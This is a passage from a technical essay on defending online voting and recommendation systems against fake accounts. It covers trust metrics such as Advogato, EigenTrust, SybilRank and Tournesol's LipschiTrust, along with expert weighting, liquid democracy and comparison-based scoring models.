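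Levien responded by judging all the accounts together. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had used network flow to decide which keys to accept. In November 1999 Levien launched Advogato, a message board for free-software developers that used a flow calculation over the whole network to decide who could post.

The calculation treats trust like water that flows from a few *seed* accounts along the vouches. Each account has a capacity, which falls with its distance from the seeds. An account with a capacity of 9 keeps one unit for itself and can pass on at most 8. The algorithm finds the largest flow that the capacities allow and accepts every account that gets to keep a unit. If Ben has a capacity of 9 and vouches for Carl, at most 8 of the attacker's accounts can get in through Ben, even if Carl has vouched for a thousand. More generally,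 if $C$ is the set of honest accounts that vouch for the attacker's accounts and $c_x$ is the capacity of account $x$, the number of bad accounts accepted is at most

$$\sum_{x \in C} (c_x - 1).$$

The drawback is that accounts compete for a limited supply. An additional vouch never reduces the number of accounts accepted, but it can cause the algorithm to drop someone it accepted before. A resident of the broadcaster's region could lose her vote because two strangers vouched for each other, which would be hard to explain to her.

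Advogato graded its members as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master and ran the calculation once for each level, ignoring vouches below that level. After about 18 months it had more than a thousand active accounts and very little spam or trolling. Levien considers this strong anecdotal evidence that the metric worked. The result is encouraging, but a message board for programmers offered attackers much less to gain than a system that hands out money or publicity.

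The security proof also has a gap, which Ruderman describes in *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*. The proof assumes that the effort needed to deceive an account is roughly proportional to its capacity, but it uses capacities as they stand after the attack. An attacker can deceive one account near the seeds, which is hard to deceive, and many distant accounts that are easy to deceive, then have the first account vouch for the others. This moves the distant accounts closer to the seeds and raises their capacities. The number of fake accounts the attacker gets trusted can therefore grow with the square of the effort.

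A reader, Matt Brubeck, objected that the attacker might be able to persuade people to vouch only for accounts he controls. Ruderman replied that the attacker could put one of his own accounts between the expensive account and the cheap ones, which would make the attack at most four times as expensive. Brubeck agreed that this worked.

### EigenTrust

Advogato's flow calculation accepts or rejects each account at a given level. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, instead give each account a number. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered almost any request with a fake file. User $i$'s raw trust in user $j$, written $s_{ij}$, is the number of satisfactory downloads that $i$ has had from $j$ minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. The algorithm ignores negative values and divides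 by the total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}.$$

This stops anyone from gaining influence by giving a friend a million points. On the broadcaster's site, $s_{ij}$ could be 1 for a vouch and 0 otherwise, so someone who vouches for four accounts gives each a quarter of their trust. If a participant trusts nobody, the algorithm assigns all of their trust to the pretrusted accounts.

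Let $C$ now be the matrix of these shares, and let $p$ be a list of numbers that add up to 1, divided among the pretrusted accounts. EigenTrust starts from $t = p$ and repeats the update

$$t \leftarrow (1-a)\,C^{\top} t + a\,p$$

until $t$ stops changing. At this *fixed point*, each account's score is a fraction $1-a$ of what its vouchers pass on to it, plus $a$ times its share of pretrust. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

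The scores also describe a random walk. A walker starts at a pretrusted account and at each step follows one of the current account's vouches with probability $1-a$, or restarts at a pretrusted account with probability $a$. An account's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there. Google's PageRank originally ranked web pages in nearly the same way, except that it followed links instead of vouches and, in its standard form, restarted at a random page on the web.

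This example uses the broadcaster's three accounts, with $a = 0.2$. Ana, who is pretrusted, vouches only for Ben. Ben vouches for Ana and Carl, and Carl vouches for nobody. All the trust starts with Ana. After one round, she has 0.2 and Ben has 0.8. After two, Ana has 0.52, Ben 0.16 and Carl 0.32. The scores swing less each round and settle at the values in the middle column of this table. The last column shows the scores if Carl then opens a fake account, Dan, and the two vouch only for each other.

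| Account | Before the fake account | After the fake account |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Carl | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Dan (fake) | – | 0.21 |

Carl overtakes Ben, the only person who vouched for him. When the walker reaches Carl, it now steps to Dan and back with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it visits Carl about 2.8 times before it restarts. Together, the attacker's accounts triple their share, from 0.15 to 0.47. Adding more fake accounts would not increase that total, because the total depends only on how often the walker arrives from Ben and how soon it restarts.

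Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, tested this kind of attack in a simulated marketplace. One fake account measurably raised the attacker's score, and fifty fake accounts more than doubled it. Traupman also found that users who gave each other top ratings all raised their scores, and he rejects the claim by Kamvar and colleagues that their system, EigenTrust, resists collusion. In their own simulations, EigenTrust had reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of users worked together against it. Both findings may well hold, because a file-sharer can avoid most bad files without exact scores. In a vote where scores determine influence, however, every participant has a reason to inflate their own.

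### What fake accounts can always exploit

A better formula cannot remove the problem entirely if it treats all accounts alike. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved this for *symmetric* reputation functions, which look only at the pattern of vouches and not at whose accounts they connect. If $F_v(G)$ is the score of account $v$ in network $G$, and $\pi$ is any relabelling of the accounts, symmetry means that

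$$F_{\pi(v)}(\pi(G)) = F_v(G).$$

Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) distinguish two kinds of protection. A scoring function is *value-Sybilproof* if an attacker cannot use fake accounts to raise his score, and *rank-Sybilproof* if he cannot use them to overtake someone ranked above him. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. This holds even if the attacker can add only one fake account.

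The reason is easiest to see if Carl can add many fake accounts. Suppose he ranks below both Ana and Ben, and he copies the network, creating a fake Ana, a fake Ben and a fake Carl who vouch for one another exactly as the originals do. Nothing in the pattern distinguishes the copies from the originals, so a symmetric function must give each copy the same score as its original. If the real Ana still ranks above Ben, the fake Ana does too, and Carl now controls an account that ranks above Ben. If Ben ranks above Ana instead, Carl's fake Ben ranks above her. Carl fails only if Ana and Ben have equal scores.

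The theorem need not apply to a function that starts from a chosen account, because such a function can distinguish the real Ana from the copy. For example, it could measure the maximum flow of trust from Ana to each account separately. Fakes behind Carl cannot increase his score, because any trust that reaches them has to pass through him. PathRank instead ranks accounts by the shortest path of trust from the chosen account. Loiseau describes it as immune to fake accounts in both senses.

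However, starting from a chosen account does not guarantee protection. In the example above, EigenTrust restarts only at Ana, yet Carl still overtook Ben with a single fake account. Loiseau says that the maximum-flow method protects scores but not ranks, whereas Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that it protects both. The disagreement seems to depend on whether an attacker may also withdraw vouches. For example, if Ana can send 2 units of trust to Carl and 1 to Ben, and Carl can send 2 to Ben, then Ben scores 3 and Carl scores 2. If Carl withdraws his vouch, Ben falls to 1 and Carl moves ahead without creating any accounts.

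Stannat and colleagues also point out, more importantly for a voting system, that fakes can gain a large combined score even if none scores higher than its creator. If Carl scores 2 under the maximum-flow method, each fake behind him can also score 2, because the method measures each account's flow separately. With scores as voting weights, a thousand fakes would give him another 2,000. PathRank has the same weakness, since a thousand fakes can all be one step behind Carl. Protecting the ranking helps someone choosing whom to trade with, but the broadcaster adds up votes, so it needs a limit on the total. Advogato tries to set this limit by making all the accounts share one flow.

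Another approach changes what the random walk measures. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, observe that two pages which link only to each other can often triple or quadruple their PageRank. They therefore score an account by the probability that the walker reaches it before restarting, and ignore repeat visits. In the example, Carl scores 0.47 with or without Dan, because nothing Carl does can affect the walker before it first reaches him.

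Dan still gets a score of 0.38. But Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that an account's total influence on everyone else's scores is at most its own score divided by the restart probability. For Carl, this limit is 0.47/0.2, or about 2.4. Hoang and colleagues criticise EigenTrust and its many variants for not guaranteeing a limit on one account's impact. Hitting time, a closely related measure, does guarantee one, provided the walk restarts only at trusted accounts.

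All of these protections give someone the power to choose the starting accounts. Advogato had four, fixed in advance in the site's software, according to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*. Kamvar and colleagues recommend very few, such as the network's designers, because one malicious starting account would undermine the whole calculation. This advice suits a file-sharing network better than a public vote. If the broadcaster started from four of its managers, residents who knew someone at the station would get more influence than equally genuine residents who did not. Adding many starting accounts from different towns would be fairer, but it would also give the attacker more targets.

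### Finding fakes by their few links

Other methods look for the boundary between genuine and fake accounts. An attacker can create any number of fake accounts and links among them, but each link to an honest account requires an honest person to accept it. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu use the term *edge-limiting assumption* for the premise that such links are scarce. The best-known methods that rely on it are SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank, which use random walks over links that both sides have accepted.

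Suppose a thousand residents have 20 links each, and ten of these 20,000 link ends lead to fake accounts. A random walk along the links, starting from a resident, has a 10/20,000 chance of crossing to the fakes at each step, or about 0.5% over ten steps. If there are 5,000 fakes, the walk has about a 0.0001% chance of ending at any given fake, compared with about 0.1% for any given resident. SybilRank starts such walks at trusted accounts and stops them early, before much of the probability reaches the fakes. It then ranks accounts by the probability that a walk ends at them, adjusted for their number of links.

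On the Spanish social network Tuenti, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected because of user reports were fake. This is a large improvement for a company deciding which accounts its staff should examine, but the figures do not measure how many fake accounts with many genuine friends escaped detection. An attacker on a governance system would try hardest to create accounts of that kind.

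The methods also rely on honest accounts being well connected to one another. Although their procedures differ, they all in effect detect communities, giving high ranks to the community around the trusted accounts and low ranks to everyone else. They can therefore also give low ranks to an honest community that has few links to the trusted accounts.

Suppose fifty residents of a mountain village have many links with one another but only two with the rest of the region. The walker has about a 0.1% chance of ending up in the village after ten steps, or 0.002% for each villager, a fiftieth of the chance for other residents. If the attacker had created only fifty fakes behind his ten links, each would have a 0.01% chance, five times that of a villager, and would rank higher. On a site about local television, the broadcaster might most need to hear from these villagers. The broadcaster could pretrust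 someone in the village, but only if it knew the village was missing.

One reply is to control how a community grows instead of classifying accounts. Suppose the rules require any group of up to half the members to have an average of at least five links per member to the rest. If fakes make up less than half of the community and have $e$ links with honest members, there can be at most $e/5$ of them. An attacker with 50 such links can therefore add at most ten fakes, because an eleventh would bring the average below five.

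In 2021 Ouri Poupko and colleagues used this idea to derive conditions under which a community can keep growing without increasing its share of fake and corrupt accounts. One version assumes that honest people tend to distrust corrupt ones, and another assumes that not too many members are corrupt at the start.

Controlled growth gives the villagers a clear but difficult way to join. Under the five-link rule, all fifty could join together once they had 250 links with other members, but they have only two. A few villagers with friends elsewhere could join earlier and vouch for others later. The broadcaster could speed this up by holding events where people from different places meet, though it could just as well register the villagers directly at such an event.

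### When friendly conversation is cheap

The bound of $e/5$ holds however clever the attacker is, but it is only useful if his number of links, $e$, is small. That was a plausible assumption when an attacker had to write every message himself. With a language model, he can run thousands of conversations at once, remember people's children and hobbies, and wait months before asking them to vouch for a fake account. Westwood's survey-answering program already kept its invented people consistent from one question to the next. If similar programs won 5,000 links instead of 50, the bound would rise from 10 fakes to 1,000.

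The network would also become harder to interpret, because fakes with links across the region would no longer form a separate cluster. A walk would reach them about as easily as it reaches genuine residents, and the isolated villagers would look more suspicious than the fakes. A site could demand more links or longer acquaintance, but a program could meet both requirements more easily than a shy person who has just moved to the area.

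A better response is to require each vouch to involve something a program cannot do remotely. The broadcaster could ask Ben to confirm that he has met Carl in person, perhaps by having their phones exchange a code when they are together. That would stop one operator from collecting vouches at his desk, although he could still pay people to attend meetings, and Ben would still not know whether Carl had a second account. The broadcaster can also limit the damage from wrong vouches, as Tournesol's algorithm LipschiTrust does by capping every account's trust and bounding the total effect of each participant's vouches.

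## From vouches to voting rights

Hoang and colleagues adapted LipschiTrust, the algorithm that turns Tournesol's vouches into trust scores, from EigenTrust.

### How LipschiTrust works

The algorithm starts by giving each account a pretrust value, which is positive for pretrusted accounts and 0 for all others. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues set the positive value to 1 in the text of *Solidago* but use 0.8 in their experiments. The live platform also used 0.8 in 2023. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that Ana's pretrust value is 1.

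An account gets a trust score above 0 only if a chain of vouches leads to it from a pretrusted account, so even a thousand fake accounts that vouch only for one another would each score 0.

Each vouch has a weight. If a participant has vouched for $k$ people, each of those vouches weighs

$$\frac{1}{k+5}.$$

The 5 is the *sink vouch*. The algorithm behaves as if every participant had also vouched for five imaginary people, whose share of the trust disappears. Without the sink, Ana's only vouch would weigh 1, and vouching for a second person would halve what Ben gets from her. She would then have a reason to stop vouching once she had helped her friends. With the sink, her second vouch only reduces the weight of Ben's from 1/6 to 1/7, while the total weight she gives out rises from 1/6 to 2/7. The sink also means that a single careless vouch transfers little trust, but honest people who vouch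 for only one or two others can't give them much trust either.

The algorithm then updates every account's trust $t$ at once:

$$t_m \leftarrow \min\left\{1,\; p_m + \beta \sum_{n \text{ vouches for } m} \frac{t_n}{k_n+5}\right\}, \qquad \beta = 0.8.$$

Here $p_m$ is account $m$'s pretrust. The decay factor $\beta$ removes a fifth of the trust at every step, so trust fades along a chain of vouches and cannot circulate forever among accounts that vouch for each other. The cap of 1 stops popular people from accumulating power. Without it, a teacher with vouches from a hundred fully trusted colleagues who had each vouched for nobody else would score 13.3 and could pass the excess on to her friends.

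LipschiTrust repeats the update until the scores stop changing. The decay guarantees that the scores converge, and that only one set of final scores is possible, because each round leaves at most 80% of the previous round's total error. For 7,000 accounts, roughly Tournesol's size in 2023, 123 rounds are enough to bring the total error below the platform's tolerance of one hundred-millionth.

If Ana is fully trusted and vouches only for Ben, he gets 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. He would need eight such people to vouch for him to reach full trust, or 19 if each had vouched for ten people. Ben has vouched for Ana and Carl, so each of his vouches weighs 1/7, and Carl gets 0.8 × 0.13/7, or about 0.015.

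### How much trust one account can create

Hoang and colleagues proved that an account's vouches can add at most $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the trust that the account would have without them. With $\beta = 0.8$, that is 4 times.

To see why, suppose the algorithm ignores every vouch Carl has given and settles on scores that give Carl trust $c$. It then starts counting his vouches and continues from those scores.

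1. In the first round, his vouches add at most $\beta c$ to the total, because their weights add up to less than 1.
2. In the second round, the accounts that gained pass on at most a fraction $\beta$ of their gains, which adds at most $\beta^2 c$.
3. Each later round adds at most $\beta$ times the previous round's gain. The cap at 1 can only make the gains smaller.

The total gain is therefore at most

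$$\beta c + \beta^2 c + \beta^3 c + \dots = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,c = 4c.$$

Since no account has more than 1 unit of trust, even the most trusted participant can create at most 4 more.

An attacker can get close to this limit, but it takes a lot of fakes. Suppose he hacks a fully trusted account and uses it to vouch for $k$ fakes, which all vouch for one another. Each fake's trust $f$ then satisfies

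$$f = \frac{\beta}{k+5} + \beta f\,\frac{k-1}{k+4}.$$

Ten fakes share 1.1 units of trust, a hundred share 3.2 and a thousand share 3.9. Fakes in a simple ring, where each vouches only for the next, never get above 0.92 together because the sink takes five sixths of what each could pass on. Carl himself has only 0.015, so his thousand fakes can have at most 0.06 between them. Under EigenTrust, a single fake tripled his accounts' share of all trust.

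The published theorem covers one account, but the proof extends to a coalition. Let $C$ be the total trust the coalition's members would have if the algorithm ignored all their vouches. Counting those vouches then adds at most $\beta C$, then $\beta^2 C$, and so on, for a total of at most $4C$. Ten fully trusted accounts acting together can therefore create at most 40 units of trust, the same limit as if they acted separately.

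A related calculation gives the most an attacker can gain from each honest person he deceives. A vouch from an honest participant carries at most 0.8/6 units into the attacker's group, and circulating it among fakes can multiply it by at most $1/(1-\beta) = 5$. Each vouch is therefore worth at most two thirds of a unit. This guarantee does not limit how many people he can deceive. If chatbots obtained 5,000 vouches from lonely or trusting residents, the limit would be about 3,300 units, far more than the trust of fifty honest voters.

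The bound also restricts honest groups. Suppose the broadcaster pretrusts one resident of the mountain village, she vouches for her 49 neighbours, and they all vouch for one another. The neighbours receive about 2.6 units in total, or about 0.05 each. An algorithm that uses only pretrust and vouches cannot give them more without giving as much to 49 fakes arranged in the same way.

### From trust to a vote on one video

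If voting rights equalled trust, each of those villagers would have a twentieth of Ana's influence, and a newcomer without vouches would have none. Tournesol therefore raises low trust scores, within a limit that it calculates separately for each video.

Let $T$ be the total trust of everyone who has judged the video. *Overtrust* is the total amount by which participants' voting rights exceed their trust. Tournesol tolerates an overtrust of

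$$2 + 0.1\,T.$$

It then looks for the minimum voting right $w$ that uses up this allowance:

$$\sum_n \max(w - t_n,\, 0) = 2 + 0.1\,T.$$

If even $w = 1$ would not use up the allowance, the minimum $w$ is 1. Each participant's voting right is the larger of $w$ and their own trust. The only person to judge a video therefore gets a full voting right, even with no vouches. If twenty people judge it and none has any trust, each gets 2/20, or 0.1.

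A private judgement counts half as much as a public one, both in the participant's final voting right and in the sums for trust and overtrust. Hoang and colleagues regard private judgements as a vulnerability because outsiders cannot audit them, although some people have good reason to fear retaliation for public ones.

The table applies the rule to the broadcaster's documentary. In each row the residents give it +1 and the attacker's 1,001 accounts give it −1, all publicly. Carl's 0.015 makes almost no difference, so the attacker's accounts count as having no trust in these figures.

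| Residents who judge the documentary | Residents' total voting right | Attacker's total voting right | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, all fully trusted | 50 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 3, all fully trusted | 3 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 2, both fully trusted | 2 | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 50, none with any trust | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.90 |

Three fully trusted residents who agree can outweigh any number of untrusted accounts. With only two, the attacker wins narrowly. With no trusted raters, he does as well as he would under a plain average, because the rule cannot distinguish his accounts from the residents'.

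His 1.9 units give him little influence, though. Under the 2023 settings, each unit of voting right could move a video's score by at most 0.1 before Tournesol converted it to the displayed scale. Two units could lift an unknown video to a displayed score of 19.6, and Tournesol recommended only videos that scored at least 20, so accounts without any trust could not get a video recommended by themselves. But about 0.04 units of trust shared among the accounts would have been enough to reach the threshold, and Carl and his fakes could have had 0.07.

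### Should unverified people count at all?

In 2021 Hoang and colleagues calculated Tournesol's public scores from verified contributors' comparisons only. An unverified contributor's comparisons affected only the recommendations on that person's own page. This rule is easy to explain and leaves untrusted accounts nothing to exploit, but it excludes most potential contributors. A resident who signs up because she cares about one documentary would find that her opinion did not affect the public scores, and she would probably not come back to collect vouches.

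The overtrust rule gives her some voting right immediately. If she is one of twenty unverified people who judge a video alongside fifty fully trusted ones, each of the twenty gets a voting right of 0.35. That is more than Ben gets from Ana's vouch, so the rule raises his voting right to 0.35 too.

But unverified people share the allowance according to how many accounts they have. If the attacker's 1,001 accounts join those twenty newcomers, each newcomer's minimum falls from 0.35 to 0.007. He takes nearly all of their influence without persuading or impersonating any of them. He can also do this on every video at once, because each video has its own allowance and an account can vote on all of them.

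Close contests are also vulnerable. Suppose the fifty trusted residents vote 28 to 22 in favour of the documentary. The attacker's allowance of 7 units is small compared with the total vote, but it exceeds the 6-unit margin, so he decides the outcome under a simple weighted majority.

Some designs assume that another system has already solved the problem. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a system in which people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. The system applies the quadratic funding formula to each side's contributions. In their example, five supporters who contribute 4 each produce a support of 100, and one objector who contributes 36 produces an objection of 36. If the objector could split that contribution across nine accounts, the objection would rise to 324 and stop the agent. Chandra and colleagues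 therefore admit only verified, distinct people, and leave the verification to an outside system.

Some allowance for unverified people seems worth the risk when a catalogue has thousands of videos and no trusted person has seen most of them. A bad score can be corrected as soon as a few trusted residents watch the video. The same allowance would be much harder to defend in a single vote on how to spend the station's budget.

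### More weight for people who know more

LipschiTrust does not account for whether a participant knows anything about the subject. Hoang and colleagues suggested in 2021 that experts should have more voting rights on technical topics such as vaccination and climate change, especially where misconceptions are widespread. They linked the question to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

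Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose voters judge independently and each picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, greater than one half. Then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If $p = 0.6$, a group of 3 is right 65% of the time, a group of 11 about 75% and a group of 101 about 98%.

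The result reverses when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.4$, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. Strnad (2025) warns in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that higher turnout can therefore make decisions worse. Suppose three doctors, each right 90% of the time, judge a claim about a vaccine. Their majority is right 97% of the time. If a hundred people who are each right 40% of the time join them with equal votes, the figure falls to about 4%.

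For independent voters of known reliability, there is an exact answer to how much more an expert should count. Start with even odds between the two options. A vote for an option from someone who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for that voter is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A doctor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The doctor therefore counts as much as 5.4 laypeople, and six laypeople who agree should outweigh her. Someone who is right half the time gets 0, and someone who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight. A negative weight counts the person's vote for the other side, a rule that a public consultation seems unlikely to announce.

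A large group may not need such weights. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) cites a 1989 result by Owen and colleagues that a majority converges on the right answer even when voters differ in reliability, as long as their average reliability is above one half. Extra weight for experts therefore matters most when few people vote or when the public is more often wrong than right. But the broadcaster has to trust some authority outside the vote to know that the public is usually wrong about vaccines. It might then be more honest to let that authority label the videos directly.

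Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists. Strnad points out that where none does, voting is at least partly a way of combining preferences. A virologist can judge whether a documentary about vaccines is accurate, but she has no special knowledge of whether the station should promote it above one about the local football club. In 2021 Tournesol let contributors rate whether a video was "reliable and not misleading" separately from whether it should be widely recommended, so it could apply expert weights to reliability alone.

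Independence is also rare. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it conflicts with competence. For example, doctors are good judges of a vaccine partly because they have read the same trials, so a misleading trial would lead them to the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises, though they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. Strnad's analysis also assumes that all voters want the correct answer, which excludes the attacker.

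Someone then has to identify the experts. Tournesol asked contributors in 2021 to report their degrees. In 2023, Hoang and colleagues raised the possibility of vouches for expertise, but the only vouches in use then were for personhood. A false vouch for expertise would be more useful to an attacker than one for personhood, because it would give him the influence of several votes instead of one.

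### Letting people pass on their votes

*Liquid democracy* lets voters choose their own experts. Each person can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, who can pass it on with any others they have received. Delegating differs from vouching because when Ana vouches for Ben, she keeps her whole voting right and he gains one of his own. If she delegates to him instead, he votes twice and she doesn't vote.

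Delegation is attractive where most people don't take part. Strnad notes that small token-holders in DAOs have little reason to study a proposal, because their votes will almost never decide it. A resident with no time to watch forty documentaries is in a similar position, and may well have a friend whose taste she trusts.

Delegation is risky when too many people choose the same friend. Suppose 99 people face a question with a right answer, and each would be right 60% of the time, independently of the others. They can instead delegate to people who are right 70% of the time.

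| Who votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All 99 people | 98% |
| One delegate with all 99 votes | 70% |
| 11 delegates with 9 votes each | 92% |
| 33 delegates with 3 votes each | 99% |

In the second row, everyone has delegated to a better judge than themselves, but the group does far worse than before because it has lost the benefit of many independent opinions.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) describes Kahng and colleagues' finding that, even if voters delegate only to more competent people, any "local" delegation mechanism that meets some minimal conditions will sometimes concentrate power enough to make the group relatively inaccurate. Caragiannis and Micha later showed that such mechanisms can do much worse than both direct voting and a dictator. The 2021 paper responds with what it considers a more realistic model of how people delegate, in which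 extreme concentration does not arise and delegation can improve accuracy.

*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) relies instead on sensible rules, such as a minimum number of final delegates and a limit on how many votes each may carry. It argues that harmful patterns would then be small parts of a large network, and that Condorcet's theorem would protect the overall result. The last two rows of the table support limiting the votes per delegate, and show that the limit may have to be quite low. But the paper goes too far in claiming that a correct result is guaranteed, because that depends on average competence above one half and on delegates who don't all make the same mistakes.

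Voting power in DAOs is highly concentrated. Strnad cites a study of 21 DAOs by Feichtinger and colleagues, which found that in 17 of them, fewer than ten token-holders or fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the voting power. Much of this comes from unequal token holdings, so it doesn't show what delegation would do among residents who start with one vote each. Concentration would still create a security risk for the broadcaster that the accuracy results leave out, because an attacker who hacked a delegate with 500 votes would control all 500. LipschiTrust's cap of 1 is designed to stop an attacker from gaining that much power through one account. Hoang and colleagues listed liquid democracy in 2023 as a possible improvement to Tournesol, but any version of it would need its own cap.

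Some projects mix trust and delegation more freely. *TEMP CHECK*, a proposal on Gitcoin's governance forum, would have members attest to one another, compute trust scores from the attestations, and use the scores to distribute voting power that one of its leaders influences. Inactive members would gradually lose their share. BlockScience and SDF's *Specification* (2023) describes a voting system for the Stellar Community Fund, a grants programme, that gives participants a bonus for being trusted by other users. The system computes the bonus with a version of PageRank, chosen because it is familiar and simple. In both designs, being trusted brings extra voting power, so members have a reason to exchange endorsements even if none of them has a fake account.

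Strnad prefers *partial abstention*, in which people use only part of their voting right when they are unsure. This gives better-informed voters more influence without letting anyone accumulate other people's votes. In 2021, Tournesol similarly let contributors rate their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3, and its algorithm adjusted their influence accordingly. The method depends on people knowing how reliable they are, and Strnad's analysis assumes that they know this exactly. It also depends on their honesty, since an attacker would claim full confidence every time.

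## Turning stated preferences into scores

Voting rights determine how much a resident's judgements count. The broadcaster must also work out what she thinks of each video, and its conclusion depends on the kind of evidence it uses.

### Clicks, stated preferences and volitions

Suppose a resident watches a celebrity gossip clip most evenings, but when the site asks whether to promote that clip or a film about local football, she picks the football film. If she thought about it for longer, she might wish she cared more about a documentary on the town's hospital. Her clicks favour the gossip clip and her stated preference is the football film, but her *volition*, or what she would prefer to prefer, is the documentary.

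A site can collect clicks for free, but they can't reveal a volition. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, borrows an example from Schuster and Lazar of someone who keeps falling for clickbait and would rather not. That person leaves the same clicks as someone who enjoys clickbait without regret. The paper concludes that a recommender designed to respect such wishes could hardly avoid asking users about them.

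People don't infer preferences from choices alone either. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), fifty people saw an agent eat at a doughnut shop more often than at a vegetarian café. When judging its preferences, they considered how it had planned its route, not just which place it chose more often.

*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) uses the term *volition learning* for the task of computing a person's volition. It suggests assuming that the preferences people state are closer to their volitions than those an algorithm infers from their behaviour. That seems plausible, but people can still state a preference hastily. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues had Tournesol record how long contributors took and how they moved the slider, hoping to learn which judgements were carefully considered. In 2024 Hoang and colleagues still listed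 volition learning as an open problem, citing a 2023 paper on it by Lechiakh and Maurer. Tournesol's scores are therefore based on stated preferences, as is the rest of this section.

### Asking for ratings or comparisons

A site can ask people to rate one video at a time or to compare two. A rating takes one click, so people give more of them, and it can show that a video is bad in absolute terms. A comparison shows only that one video is better than another, and people have to keep both videos in mind to make it.

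Ratings distinguish poorly between the items people like most. If a resident gives five stars to thirty documentaries, those ratings don't show which of them to put on the site's front page. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of videos about climate change. Rating a denialist video as harmful is easy, but deciding which of two good explainers deserves more viewers is harder and more informative. Comparisons also reduce, but don't remove, the effect of viewers' differing standards. Most of the studies the paper cites favour comparisons, though one reaches the opposite conclusion.

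### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea. Give each video a positive strength $p$, and suppose that the chance of someone choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, people choose A 75% of the time. Now write each strength as $p = e^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the video's score, and divide top and bottom by $e^{\theta_A}$:

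$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of 1 gives odds of $e$ to 1, or about 73%.

To fit the model, a computer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the total of a penalty, or *loss*, for each comparison. If $t = \theta_A - \theta_B$, and $r$ is 1 when the person chose A and −1 when they chose B, the loss is

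$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-rt}\right).$$

In 2021 Tournesol used this formula with its slider setting $r$ to any value from −1 to 1. But when a contributor leaves the slider in the middle to show that two videos are equally good, $r = 0$ and the loss is $\ln 2$ whatever the scores are. The judgement therefore has no effect on the scores, and Hoang and colleagues pointed out at the time that it is equivalent to not contributing.

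Slight preferences cause a similar problem. At $r = 0.1$ the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so the formula treats "A is very slightly better" as a weak reason to push the two videos' scores ever further apart. A person who says this probably means that the scores should be close. Statisticians had extended the model to ties by 1970, but that extension covers only win, lose and draw, and a slider has many more positions.

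### A model for graded judgements

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, solved this by first asking what judgements people would give if two entities were equally good. They call the distribution of those judgements the *root law*, $f$. If A leads B by $\theta$, the model multiplies the probability of each judgement $r$ by $e^{r\theta}$, which favours judgements on A's side, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

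$$p(r \mid \theta) = \frac{f(r)\,e^{r\theta}}{\int f(s)\,e^{s\theta}\,ds}.$$

If the only possible judgements are 1 and −1, and both are equally likely when the two options have equal scores, this model becomes the Bradley-Terry model with scores half as large.

Tournesol uses a *uniform* root law, which makes every position between −1 and 1 equally likely when two videos are equally good. Then $f = 1/2$, and the integral is

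$$\int_{-1}^{1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{s\theta}\,ds = \frac{\sinh\theta}{\theta}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm of the probability, and dropping a constant, gives the loss for one comparison:

$$\ln\frac{\sinh\theta}{\theta} - r\theta.$$

The slope of this loss is $(\coth\theta - 1/\theta) - r$. The part in brackets is the average judgement under the model when A leads by $\theta$. It is 0 for no lead, 0.31 for a lead of 1 and 0.80 for a lead of 5. The loss is lowest where this average equals the actual judgement, $r$, so a slider in the middle now moves the two scores closer together.

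The uniform root law is psychologically implausible, because someone who thinks two videos are equally good is surely more likely to leave the slider near the middle than to push it to the end. In practice, the law makes the model treat any single judgement as weak evidence, which is a reasonable precaution when contributors are hasty.

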